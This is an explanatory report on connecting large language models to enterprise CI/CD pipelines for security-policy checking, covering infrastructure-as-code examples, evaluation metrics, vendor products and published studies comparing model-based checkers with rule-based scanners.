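# Large language models in enterprise DevSecOps: checking security policy and predicting threats in delivery pipelines

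## Delivery pipelines, security policies and how a checker is judged

A delivery pipeline is the series of automated steps that build, test and release each change to software. Engineers also call it a CI/CD pipeline, for continuous integration (merging small changes often) and continuous delivery or deployment (keeping the merged software ready for release, or releasing it automatically). *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024) points out that the pipeline is itself a target, since whoever subverts one step can reach everyone who installs the result. In the Solorigate attack, the attackers delivered software to multiple government agencies through a single point of compromise.

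DevSecOps is the practice of building security checks into every stage of software development and operation. It extends DevOps, which joined development and operations teams that had worked separately. According to *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), companies traditionally added security at the very end of development. Moving the checks earlier is called "shift left", and the argument for it is mostly about cost. A developer who still has the file open can fix a fault in a minute, while the same fault in a running system may go unnoticed until a breach.

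### One change on its way to production

Suppose a developer at an insurance company has to set up cloud storage for the finance department's quarterly reports. NIST divides the route of such a change into seven phases (Plan, Develop, Build, Test, Release, Deploy and Operate) and places control gates along it, which are technical or organisational checks that the change must pass before it moves on.

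In the Plan phase, the team writes down what the storage must do and who may read it. Security staff also carry out threat modelling, in which they use the system's design to list how someone could attack it and what would prevent that. The developer then writes the change and ideally runs some analysis tools on it before committing it (recording it in the shared store that keeps every version of the company's code). A commit does not yet alter the main version, so the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. Colleagues review it with the help of automated tools that comment on the lines concerned.

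During the Build phase, the pipeline compiles the code, fetches the outside components it needs and packages everything to run on a server. Scanners search the files for passwords and keys left in by mistake, and other tools check where the components came from and whether their cryptographic signatures are valid. In the Test phase, the pipeline starts the package in a temporary environment, where security tests attack the running program from outside or feed it malformed input to see whether it breaks. Scanners for source code, third-party components and infrastructure files also run here, even if the developer has already run them. NIST's model deliberately repeats some checks to confirm that the earlier phases worked.

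Release moves the tested package into the company's store of approved software, possibly after a last check against policy. NIST recommends that automated controls support, rather than replace, a person's decision to release. The pipeline then installs the package on the production systems, where monitoring tools check for intrusions, departures from policy and newly published weaknesses in components that were considered sound at release. Their findings go back to the planners as new work.

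*LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) divides the pipeline differently, into six stages, with Review as a separate stage after Test. In many companies these two overlap, because the pipeline tests a pull request while colleagues are still reading it. The exact order matters less than how much power a company gives each check. An advisory check comments on a change and leaves the decision to people, while a blocking check can stop the change. Mistakes by a blocking check are more serious because they can delay a release, whereas a mistaken comment wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time.

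### A storage bucket left open

The finance department's storage will be set up from a file rather than by hand on a web page. Most large companies now use this approach, called infrastructure as code, to set up servers, networks and permissions automatically. The developer describes the desired result in a file, and a tool compares it with what exists and makes the necessary changes. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one of the best-known of these tools. The following Terraform file creates a "bucket", the storage unit of Amazon's S3 service, and leaves it open to the whole internet.

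```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-quarterly-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_ownership_controls" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  rule {
    object_ownership = "BucketOwnerPreferred"
  }
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "reports" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  block_public_acls       = false
  block_public_policy     = false
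  ignore_public_acls      = false
  restrict_public_buckets = false
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_acl" "reports" {
  depends_on = [
    aws_s3_bucket_ownership_controls.reports,
    aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block.reports,
  ]
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  acl    = "public-read"
}
```

The last line sets the bucket's access control list (ACL) to `public-read`, which lets anyone read its contents. An ACL records who may do what with the bucket. Before April 2023, that line alone was enough to make a new bucket public. Since then, as AWS's *Heads-Up* announced, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has blocked public access and disabled ACLs on every new bucket by default. The middle of the file turns off both protections, in the same way as an example that Pulumi, the maker of a rival tool, publishes for its users. Developers copy such examples, often because something failed to load and the longer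 version made the error go away.

A static analyser, a tool that checks code or configuration against fixed rules without running it, can catch this before any bucket exists. It splits the file into resources and their settings, then compares the settings with its rules. One rule in the scanner Trivy, described in Aqua Security's *S3 Buckets not publicly accessible through ACL*, fails a bucket whose `acl` is `public-read` and passes one whose `acl` is `private`. Its severity is "high". The scanner KICS has a rule, rated "medium", that detects a different part of the same mistake, the line `block_public_acls = false`. Both rules take little compute and give the same result on the same file every time, and a developer who doubts a warning can look up exactly what triggered it.

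### Where fixed rules fall short

A security policy is a rule that an organisation sets for its own systems, and many policies are specific to that organisation. Checkov, a widely used analyser for infrastructure files, comes with more than 750 ready-made rules for common mistakes. None of them covers the insurance company's policy that only the finance department may read quarterly reports, because the tool's makers don't know the company's departments. Checkov accepts custom rules in the programming language Python or in YAML, a plain format for structured data, but somebody has to write them, test them and change them when the policy changes.

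Faults that depend on several files are harder to check. Terraform lets a developer define a bucket in one file, its access block in another and the value of `acl` in a third, so a rule that tests one setting at a time can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a bucket with a public ACL in one resource and a block that cancels it in another. A rule that tests only the ACL would flag this bucket even though the public cannot reach it. Datadog has a separate rule for the contradiction, but one of the examples it lists as compliant keeps the public ACL and turns the ACL blocks off, so that the two settings agree. Wherever ACLs are enabled, that bucket is open to everyone, and another rule has to catch it.

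Toolmakers have narrowed this gap. Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing Checkov 2.0* acknowledges that standard static analysis cannot follow the relationships between resources, and presents a graph that links them so that a rule can test a whole chain. One of its examples suggests a remaining difficulty. Whether a server needs strict protection depends on whether its network serves customers or only a test environment, and the graph contains that fact only if someone has recorded it in the files.

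Rules can also go out of date. An analyser can't check a new cloud service's settings until someone writes rules for them, and a provider can change what an existing setting does. In April 2023, AWS changed the effect of `acl = "public-read"` on new buckets. Before the change, that line by itself made a new bucket public. Afterwards it no longer did, but a rule that matched the text of the line would still report it.

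Checkers also raise false alarms, which are warnings about something that is not a real fault. In its documentation for *AWS S3 bucket ACL grants READ permission to everyone*, Palo Alto Networks accepts that buckets hosting static websites should be public. But the rule tests the ACL, which does not record what a bucket is for, so a marketing team that publishes its website from a bucket gets the same high-severity warning as the developer who exposed the reports. A company with two hundred such website buckets would get two hundred of these warnings from one rule, and Checkov alone has hundreds of rules. People who have dismissed 150 false alarms tend not to read the next warning closely, so they may miss a real exposure like that of the reports.

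### Policies as programs, threats as lists

Policy as code is security policy written as a program that a machine can run against a proposed change. The usual engine is Open Policy Agent, which the CD Foundation, an industry body for delivery pipelines, describes as general-purpose: companies use it across services, pipelines and infrastructure. Its rules are in a language called Rego. This one forbids publicly readable buckets:

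```rego
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.plan.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_acl"
  r.change.after.acl == "public-read"
  msg := sprintf("%s is publicly readable", [r.address])
}
```

When every condition between the braces holds for the same resource, the engine adds a message to the list named `deny`. HashiCorp describes how its hosted Terraform service uses such a rule. Terraform first works out a plan, the list of changes it would make. The service converts the plan into a single data file and runs Open Policy Agent on it to get the `deny` list. If the list is empty, the plan passes. Because the plan already combines the settings from all the developer's files, a Rego rule avoids some of the trouble with scattered values. It can also cover matters that no general scanner would, such as HashiCorp's suggested rules that keep production systems in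 the correct region or forbid new deployments on Fridays. But a Rego rule is still a fixed rule, and someone who understands both the policy and the language has to write it. Mistakes in translating the policy into Rego can be hard to spot.

Policy checks test whether a change obeys known rules, while threat modelling starts from the attacker. Security teams use standard lists for threat modelling so that they do not overlook whole classes of attack. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, helps a team think of what could go wrong in a design. It has six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The open bucket is a case of information disclosure. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025)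 applies STRIDE to the pipeline itself and matches each threat with controls from published security standards. ATT&CK, a far more detailed catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, helps a team work out how an intruder would carry out an attack. It records techniques that real attackers have used, such as taking data from cloud storage, and groups them by the attacker's immediate aim.

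### Why language models look attractive here

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the likely next piece of a text, then trained further to follow instructions. Because the training text includes both ordinary prose and code, a company can give the model its written policy ("only finance may read the quarterly reports"), the Terraform files, the name of the bucket and the developer's description of the change, and ask whether they are consistent. Nobody has to translate the policy into Rego first, and these materials often make clear what the bucket is for, which the fixed rule could not take into account.

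NIST already uses generative AI in its demonstration project for tasks that include supporting threat modelling and analysing vulnerability reports, and people review everything it produces. NIST also lists the risks, including inaccurate output, invented security recommendations and leaks of confidential data. A model may give different verdicts on the same file on different days, and its wrong verdicts read as fluently as its right ones. The harm depends partly on how the company connects the model to its pipeline. It also depends on how often the model wrongly passes a file and how often it wrongly flags one, so both kinds of error have to be counted.

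### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Take 100 configuration files, of which 20 contain a real fault and 80 do not, and a checker that gives one verdict on each.

| | Checker warns | Checker passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Sound files (80) | 8 | 72 |

The checker issued 24 warnings, of which 16 were right and eight were false alarms (false positives). It also passed four faulty files as clean, and these are missed faults (false negatives). Its precision, the share of warnings that are right, is 16/24, or 67%. Its recall, the share of real faults that it finds, is 16/20, or 80%, because there were 20 real faults including the four it missed.

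Counting all correct verdicts together would flatter the checker. It got 88 files out of 100 right, but a program that passed every file without looking would get 80. Researchers therefore prefer precision and recall, and often combine them in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the F1 is about 73%. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A checker that issued only one warning, and was right, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. The ordinary average of those would be 52.5%, but the F1 would be below 10%.

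F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but companies seldom do. Developers may not tolerate a blocking check with low precision, while a security team might accept many false alarms from an advisory check on payment systems to avoid missing one fault. Precision also falls when faults are rarer in the pipeline than in the test. Scores also depend on whether researchers grade whole files or individual faults. If they grade whole files, a checker that flags the finance department's file for a missing label gets full marks even if it misses the open bucket. Grading each fault separately would reveal the error.

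Judging a checker also requires knowing the right answers, and some of the ways researchers get them are much closer to real operation than others. Chitraju and Pritom grade evaluations on such a scale, from prototypes and benchmarks through realistic repositories to use in production. For language models in delivery pipelines, the evidence starts with tests on configuration files with known faults, then experiments that run the rules and repairs a model has written, and then threat predictions that experts score or researchers try out as attacks. Past alarms from a company's own records are closer to practice, and observations of systems in daily use are closer still. The last kind of evidence comes from experiments in which researchers try to make the checks fail.

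## How a language model is connected to a delivery pipeline

Teams usually connect a language model to a delivery pipeline at the pull request. *Technical Strategy Evolution from CI/CD to LLM-Assisted Agentic Pipelines*, a University of Gothenburg thesis that includes case studies of ten companies, found this to be the most practical point. Many delays arise there, and the material a model has to read is already in one place.

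Product documentation and engineers' own accounts show how companies build these systems, including whether a check can stop a merge, but not how well the systems work, such as how often a check stops the right merge.

Two products from late 2026 differ in whether they can block a merge. GitHub, where many companies store their code and review changes to it, offers AI Scan, which was the subject of *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can't Cover* (Smith, 2026) in October. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the tool uses a language model to check files that CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, does not cover, such as PHP code, shell scripts and Terraform files, and can only comment on them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers a scanner called Claude Security. In December, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith,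 2026) covered its integration with GitHub Actions, the GitHub service that runs pipeline steps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* documentation, a scan run this way can block the merge.

### What the model receives

Suppose the insurance company has closed its open bucket, and a developer now wants a dashboard to show figures from the quarterly reports. The developer adds a permission in a file named `dashboard.tf`:

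```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "dashboard_read" {
  name = "read-quarterly-reports"
  role = aws_iam_role.dashboard.id

  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = ["s3:GetObject"]
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-quarterly-reports/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

This lets the role `dashboard` read every file in the bucket. In AWS, a role is an identity that people or programs can take on to get its permissions. Nothing here is public and the permission is read-only, so it would pass a rule against open buckets. But the company's policy reserves the reports for the finance department, and another file, `roles.tf`, lets all sales staff take on this role.

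AI Scan runs when a developer opens a pull request and again after each new commit. Anthropic also sells a reviewer that looks for bugs of every kind. According to its *Code Review* documentation, customers can choose one review when the pull request opens, a review after every push (each upload of new commits), or reviews only on request. A single review is cheaper, but it would miss a permission that the developer adds the next day.

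The model doesn't scan every change. AI Scan skips pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of a project, often made by outsiders. It also skips those from Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating outside components. In the sample set-up for Claude Security, Dependabot's pull requests pass without a scan, and so do drafts until the developer marks them ready. A green tick therefore doesn't always mean that a model has scanned the change.

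Next, the pipeline collects the changed lines, called the diff, and the context needed to understand them. The diff for the dashboard does not reveal the violation, because the list of people who can use the role is in `roles.tf`. Claude Security uses agents, which are model processes that can open files and run searches by themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* plugin page, these agents read the whole repository (the project's shared store of code) even when they scan a single change. Other relevant facts, such as whether the sales department employs outside contractors, may not be in the repository. A user can give Claude Security up to ten files of background, but Anthropic warns that a wrong statement in them can hide a vulnerability.

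The pipeline should remove any secrets from the collected text before the text leaves the company. Somebody may have left a database password in `roles.tf`, for example, and the model doesn't need it. A company can run a secret scanner over the text and replace each match with a label. GitHub (2024) describes its own scanner as searching for known types of secrets, such as tokens and private keys. Such a scanner could easily miss a password made of ordinary words.

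The model also needs the relevant policy. The simplest way to supply it is to keep the rules in the repository. Code Review looks for a file named `REVIEW.md` and passes its contents to the agents that find and verify faults. Anthropic advises teams to keep this file short, because a long one dilutes the most important rules. An insurer with several hundred pages of security policy can instead split the policy into passages and have a search program pick out the few that concern storage and access. If the search misses the passage on quarterly reports, the model will probably approve the dashboard's permission.

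A team cannot add its own policy text to AI Scan, which uses GitHub's prompts and does not read instruction files in the repository. AI Scan can check a Terraform file for common weaknesses, such as disabled security controls, but it cannot check a rule specific to the organization, such as one that allows only finance to read certain reports.

Everything collected so far goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives. For the dashboard, the prompt might contain the rule ("DATA-12: only the finance department may read quarterly reports"), the new permission and the relevant part of `roles.tf`. The prompt must also define what counts as serious. In an example from Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a team reserves the label "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, and caps minor remarks at five per review. The prompt should also clearly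 mark where the developer's text begins and ends, since that text could contain instructions.

### From an answer to a decision

A pipeline can't act on a paragraph of prose, so the prompt asks for an answer in fixed fields. For the dashboard, a correct one could look like this:

```json
{
  "policy": "DATA-12",
  "verdict": "violation",
  "severity": "high",
  "location": "dashboard.tf:9",
  "evidence": "roles.tf:14",
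  "reason": "Sales staff can use this role and would gain read access."
}
```

A program can use these fields to put the comment beside the right line and count the serious findings. Claude Security also saves its findings in SARIF, a standard format for scan results, so a company can view them alongside findings from its older scanners. Correct formatting doesn't guarantee correct content, because the model can fill in every field and still cite a line that does not exist.

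A second tool can catch some of these errors. For the dashboard, a short script can confirm that both cited lines exist, and a query on the Terraform plan can confirm that the role would gain read access. A script can't settle whether "the finance department" in the policy includes an analyst on loan to sales. Anthropic uses more model calls for questions like this. Code Review's verification step compares each suspected fault with the code's actual behaviour, and Claude Security has separate agents examine each finding before reporting it. A fixed tool gives more independent confirmation, because a second call to the same model may repeat the first one's mistake.

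*AI in the Pipeline* (Rao, 2025), an article for the computing association USENIX, describes what happened without this step. Rao, a software engineer at Wiser Solutions, put a language model into a company pipeline to comment on changes, suggest tests and annotate release logs. The model flagged an import (a line that loads outside code) as unused and suggested that a developer delete it, although the function just below used it. It also suggested Jest, a JavaScript testing tool, for a project that contained no JavaScript.

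Rao then wrote validators, small programs that check the model's comments. When the model reports an unused import, the validator runs a static analyser on the changed files and looks for that type of fault. If the validator cannot confirm a comment, the pipeline still posts it, but labels it "[Advisory]". Before Rao introduced the label, reviewers felt obliged to fix everything the model suggested.

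The validator in the article's sample code can fail because it accepts the model's comment if the analyser finds any unused import in the changed files. A false comment about one import would pass if a different import was unused. A stricter validator would also compare the import name and line in the comment with those the analyser found.

The company decides whether the finding can block the change. On GitHub, each check ends with a result such as success, failure or neutral, and the company's branch protection rules list the checks that a change must pass before anyone can merge it. If the model's check is on that list, the dashboard change waits until the developer removes the permission or someone with the authority grants an exception.

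Either way, the company needs a log. An auditor may ask months later why sales staff could read the reports, and running the check again might not help, because two Claude Security scans of the same code can produce different findings. The log should keep the original answer, the commit, the model's version, the prompt, the policy text and the name of anyone who overruled the check. Claude Security records the commit, the depth of the scan and how thoroughly its agents verified the results. Git ignores the folder that holds these records by default, so a company that wants an audit trail has to delete one settings file and commit the folder.

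The company has to decide beforehand whether a change goes through unchecked (failing open) or waits (failing closed) when the model is slow or does not answer. Code Review fails open. A review that breaks down or exceeds its time limit ends with a neutral result, and once the company reaches its monthly spending limit, Code Review skips the review and posts a comment explaining why. AI Scan also produces no findings once the budget is used up, so the dashboard's permission could then go live without any check. Failing closed would prevent this, but an outage at the model's supplier would stop every release, including urgent repairs. A company might reasonably fail closed for changes to permissions and open for everything else.

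### Advisory or blocking

The usual advice is to let scanners with fixed rules block merges. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends making them required checks and stopping any merge with a high or critical finding. A language model's verdicts are less consistent, so a developer whose merge it blocks might pass on the second attempt without changing anything.

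Makers of model-based checks have mostly been more cautious. AI Scan's findings cannot fail GitHub's code scanning check. Code Review always returns a neutral result, though a team can write a pipeline step that reads its count of important findings and blocks the merge. Qodex, a smaller vendor, also makes its review advisory by default. If a customer turns on blocking, the review blocks a merge only for verified findings at or above a chosen severity.

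GitHub's published figures from internal testing of its AI detections do not show whether the findings are reliable enough to block a merge. Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* reported in March 2026 that the system had processed more than 170,000 findings in 30 days and that over 80% of developer feedback was positive. Neither precision nor recall can be calculated from these figures, because developers can like a comment that is wrong and cannot give feedback on a fault that the scanner missed.

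Claude Security's job in GitHub Actions scans the change, posts a review with suggested fixes and can block the merge, but it never applies a fix itself. Anthropic tells customers to use the job only in repositories where they trust everyone who can push, because anyone who adds text or code to the pull request's branch can influence the scan. They could also make the scan run their code and spend the company's model budget. By default, the job fails on pull requests from forks. With these limits, it is a reasonable guard against honest mistakes like the dashboard's permission but a much weaker one against a malicious employee.

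A company can also let the model approve changes. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Approvals, which Anthropic released in beta in November 2026. A policy file in the team's repository states which routine changes Claude may approve and which need a person. Anthropic recommends that most customers run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode before requiring its approval. Meta already has its own automatic approval system. Approval carries a different risk from blocking, because a human reviewer may still notice the dashboard's permission if a blocking check misses it, but a person may never look at the change if the model approves it in the reviewer's place.

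The Gothenburg thesis observed that companies and researchers rarely connect language-model agents directly to a pipeline's control flow or its gating decisions (whether a change may proceed). It attributed this to researchers concentrating on agent design and neglecting how pipelines work internally. It recommended using agents as constrained components under human supervision. Vendors now sell products that make this connection, but the availability of a blocking option does not show how many companies have switched it on.

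### During the build or after it

Rao first placed the model in the critical path, the sequence of steps that must finish before a change can proceed. Long prompts, retries and slow replies increased the pipeline's running time from about eight minutes to between 18 and 22. Rao then moved the model to a separate job that starts only after the build and tests succeed and posts its comments when they are ready.

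Running the check after the build removes the delay, but a colleague may merge the dashboard's permission before the comment arrives. If the pipeline applies infrastructure changes automatically, sales staff will then have access within minutes. An after-build check therefore works better for giving advice than for blocking changes. One compromise is to run the model alongside the tests and hold only the merge until both have finished. The wait can still be noticeable, since Code Review takes 20 minutes on average.

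Some scans start later still. The managed version of Claude Security, which runs on Anthropic's machines, scans new commits after they have landed. GitHub can scan the existing code on a project's main branch (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*). These scans delay nobody and can find old faults, but a fault they find may already be live.

Rao also added a circuit breaker, a control that switches off the model's step when it takes too long or costs too much. The step stays off until somebody resets it, and the build continues without it. The short script in the article, however, does not enforce its 30-second limit, because it measures the time only after the call has ended instead of interrupting the call. If a call hung for ten minutes, the job would wait ten minutes before the script threw the answer away.

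Rao also had to limit spending. Each call cost pennies, but dozens of pull requests, with several prompts for each and repeated attempts, led to what Rao calls runaway bills, so Rao restricted the number of calls and the length of the prompts. More thorough products cost far more per change. Code Review averages $15 to $25 per review, so a company with 200 pull requests a week would pay about $4,000 a week to review each one once, or about $12,000 if later pushes brought the total to three reviews each.

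Rao still judged the experiment worthwhile, mainly for the summaries of new releases and the suggested tests. One of those tests passed an empty list to a function and exposed a fault that a recent change had introduced. The summaries also needed checking, since one wrongly listed a feature as removed. The article gives no count of right and wrong comments, so it is better evidence of the kinds of errors that can occur than of their frequency.

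### One model or several

A company can ask several models, or one model several times, and take a vote. Suppose that each call misses a faulty permission 20% of the time and that the errors are independent. With three calls and a majority vote, the check misses the fault only if at least two calls miss it:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The miss rate falls from 20% to about 10%, at three times the price. If a single warning is enough to flag the change, the miss rate falls below 1%, but a 10% false-alarm rate per call becomes 27% for the three together. These figures assume that the calls make errors independently, which is unlikely when they all go to the same model. If the model misreads how AWS roles work, all three calls may pass the dashboard for the same reason, and the two extra calls will have added cost without catching the error. Models from different makers may share fewer errors,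 but using them means sending the code to more suppliers.

Anthropic mostly divides the work among agents instead of having them vote. In Code Review, each agent looks for a different class of fault, and the verification step then filters the results. Claude Security has a more thorough setting for scanning changes, in which more agents read the same change. This setting takes longer than the ordinary high setting and costs several times as much.

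### Where the code goes

A company that uses a vendor's service has to send the vendor its code, and often a description of how its systems could be attacked. The managed version of Claude Security has been in public beta since April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). It now scans with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for security work. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* states that the service does not support zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier stores none of the customer's data after processing it. The service also does not support encryption keys that the customer controls. An insurer whose contracts require either would need a different service.

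For such customers, Anthropic offers the plugin, which runs in their own Claude Code sessions or pipeline and uses the models included in their account. It does not give access to the managed service's Mythos scans. The stored files and reports stay inside the customer's environment, but the model still has to read the code, and users of the command-line version must name the provider that will receive it. Anthropic's *Claude Security* product page nevertheless advertises the plugin as keeping all code inside the customer's environment.

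A company that never allows code to leave its network cannot use the pull-request version of either product. AI Scan does not support self-hosted runners, which are a company's own machines that run pipeline steps, and Claude Security's job must run on a machine hosted by GitHub.

The remaining option is to download a model and run it on the company's own hardware. The code then stays inside the company, and releases don't depend on an outside supplier that could change the model without notice or have an outage. The company has to pay for the machines and the staff to maintain them, and it may have to accept a smaller model. In the Gothenburg thesis, only models with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) came close to matching meaning reliably across different kinds of documents. Smaller models did better when the researchers coordinated several of them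 and refined the prompts. Checking the dashboard's permission requires this kind of matching, because the model has to connect a sentence of policy, a block of Terraform and a list of staff in another file.

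## Tests of policy checking on configuration files with known faults

The simplest way to test a model-based check is to give it files whose faults the researchers already know and count its right and wrong answers. Researchers can do this without access to a company's pipeline and without running the configured systems, and another team can repeat the test later with a newer model.

Researchers usually start by collecting configuration files from public projects. They then need an answer key that lists the faults in each file. To make one, they can have people review the files, run an existing scanner, or plant the faults themselves. They give each model a prompt and a file, then compare its reply with the key to calculate precision, recall and F1. These scores depend on the model, the share of files that are faulty, and how the key was made.

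### A score of 0.95 on synthetic files

*Practical Integration of Large Language Models into Enterprise CI/CD Pipelines*, an industry-track study from the IEEE's CISOSE conference in 2025, tested a set-up much like the insurance company's. The set-up added language models to conventional scans and used the models to check Terraform templates, cloud access policies and Kubernetes manifests against security policy. Kubernetes is widely used to run packaged applications across many servers, and a manifest is the file that specifies what it should run and with which permissions. On 500 synthetic test cases, an ensemble (a combination of several checkers) reached an F1 of 0.95 with a delay of 3.1 seconds, which would barely hold up a pull request.

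An F1 of 0.95 is hard to interpret alone. A checker gets about 0.95 if it raises no false alarms but misses one fault in ten, or if it finds every fault but one in ten of its warnings is false. The score also depends on the share of faulty files. A program that flagged every file without reading it would score about 0.95 if 450 of the 500 cases were faulty, and 0.67 if half were.

The study's abstract does not report precision, recall or the share of faulty cases. It also omits the names of the models, what the ensemble combined, how the researchers made and labelled the cases, and how the conventional scanners scored on their own. Without the scanners' scores, readers cannot tell how many complex violations the rule-based tools missed, which weakens the abstract's claim that models can detect such violations. The result suggests that a combined check can do well on files made for a test.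 Real files tend to be messier, and a study of two older models gives some idea of how much difference that makes.

### From short snippets to complete scripts

In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could detect security smells in files for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that install and configure software on servers. Security smells are patterns in code that suggest a weakness, such as a password written into the file, a download over an unencrypted connection or a service that accepts traffic from any network address.

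For the answer key, a doctoral student and a master's student independently read 2,569 code snippets from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions. They found 169 with a fault, and a professor helped to settle their disagreements. The two then did the same for 430 complete scripts from GitHub, of which 341 were faulty and 89 clean. Their agreement was high in both rounds, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 0.89. (Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.)

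The general prompt was "As a security expert, please analyze the code from a security perspective." With this prompt, GPT-4o found 80% of the faults in the Stack Overflow snippets and Gemini found 71%. In the complete GitHub scripts, GPT-4o found 42% and Gemini found 51%.

Part of the fall comes from a different mix of faults. Of the 341 faults in the GitHub scripts, 75 were "suspicious comments", such as a TODO note beside an unfinished security setting. GPT-4o found only seven of these, and the snippets contained none. But the models also did worse on the same type of fault. In Ansible files, GPT-4o found 92% of the passwords and other secrets in the snippets but only 38% of those in the scripts. Firouzi and colleagues think the variables and configuration details in real scripts make the faults harder to spot, whereas people shorten and simplify the code they post with a question. Delivery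 pipelines handle complete files, so the lower figures are the ones relevant to a company.

The researchers then tried a guided prompt. They asked the model to identify the configuration tool, list the security faults typical of that tool, and check the code for each one. They also asked it to examine the comments and answer in a fixed format. On the GitHub scripts, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 58% to 89%, and Gemini's rose from 66% to 74%. The gains on the snippets were smaller because the models had already found most of the faults there.

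The scripts and the answer key stayed the same, so the large difference in GPT-4o's score must come mostly from the prompt. GPT-4o found about 160 more faults with the guided prompt, including 80 hard-coded secrets and 65 suspicious comments. The guided prompt mentioned comments explicitly and the general prompt did not, so some of the gain came from telling the model what the graders would count. A human reviewer might not report a TODO comment as a security fault either. Without the comments, GPT-4o's share of faults found still rises from about 52% to 88%.

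Some results got worse with the guided prompt. Gemini found 16 of the 27 unencrypted connections in the Ansible scripts with the general prompt, but none with the guided one. It may have left this fault off the list that the guided prompt told it to write, and then not checked for it. Both models also raised many more false alarms about excessive administrator rights in Ansible scripts. Only 7% of GPT-4o's warnings of that type were right, down from 25%, although the sample contained just five real cases. A team that rewrites its prompt should compare the results for each type of fault, because the total can improve even when the model has stopped finding one type.

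Four out of five scripts in the sample were faulty, which makes high precision easier to reach. With the guided prompt, GPT-4o's precision was 84% for Ansible and 96% for Puppet. A program that marked every script as faulty would have had a precision of 79% and an F1 of 88%, almost the same as GPT-4o's F1, but it could not have named the fault, as GPT-4o did.

Both models usually advised how to remove the fault, and GPT-4o wrote corrected code in 15% of the GitHub cases. Nobody ran the corrections, and a repair can seem to work without removing the fault. The models were also poor at avoiding these faults in their own code. Firouzi and colleagues gave them 89 requests that invited a mistake, such as encrypting a password with the outdated SHA1 method, and each model wrote fully secure code for only 7%.

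### Models against scanners

*A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, a master's thesis by Bin Bari (2026) at the University of Turku, tested four language models and three scanners on the same 56 Terraform repositories. The repositories contained 744 files and 86 known faults in eight categories, including public storage, missing encryption and overly broad permissions. Each checker in effect gave 448 verdicts, one for each category in each repository.

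Bin Bari tested every model twice. In the first run, the prompt listed the eight categories and included the Terraform files. In the second, a search program also added the most similar code from 100 other repositories, labelled as secure or insecure, as examples. The thesis reports the number of faults found and the precision, which together give the approximate number of false alarms.

| Checker | Faults found (of 86) | False alarms (approximate) |
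|---|---|---|
| tfsec (scanner) | 79 | 81 |
| Checkov (scanner) | 75 | 119 |
| Terrascan (scanner) | 45 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with examples | 82 | 120 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 with examples | 74 | 162 |
| o4-mini | 65 | 96 |
| o4-mini with examples | 53 | 73 |
| Devstral 2 | 47 | 122 |
| Devstral 2 with examples | 58 | 113 |

Sonnet 4.6 with examples found the most faults, three more than tfsec. It also raised about 40 more false alarms, and its precision was 41%, compared with 49% for tfsec. The table's count of false alarms for Sonnet may be too low, since the thesis also gives an accuracy of 64% for this run, which would imply about 155. Bin Bari concludes that language models could replace scanners, but acknowledges that they did not reduce false alarms. This many extra false alarms might be acceptable in an advisory check, but hardly in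 a blocking one.

The examples had very different effects on the four models. GPT-5.1 found 30 more faults with them but also raised about 70 more false alarms. o4-mini raised fewer false alarms but missed 12 faults that it would otherwise have found. A company that moves to a newer model can't assume that a prompt which helped the old one will still help.

Results also differed by type of fault. Sonnet 4.6 did better than tfsec on secrets in the code, unrestricted outgoing traffic and development settings left in production. In one repository, models detected the combination of a name containing "test" and a network that gave its machines public addresses, which all three scanners missed. But tfsec did better on public storage and overly broad permissions, the categories closest to the insurance company's open bucket and its dashboard.

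The answer key may have favoured tfsec, as Bin Bari points out. The dataset's creators ran tfsec on the repositories and then had people verify the results. If a model found a real fault that tfsec had no rule for and the reviewers also missed, the finding would count as a false alarm. Yet tfsec's precision on this key was only 49%, so either the reviewers must have removed some of its warnings or the thesis must have categorised them differently.

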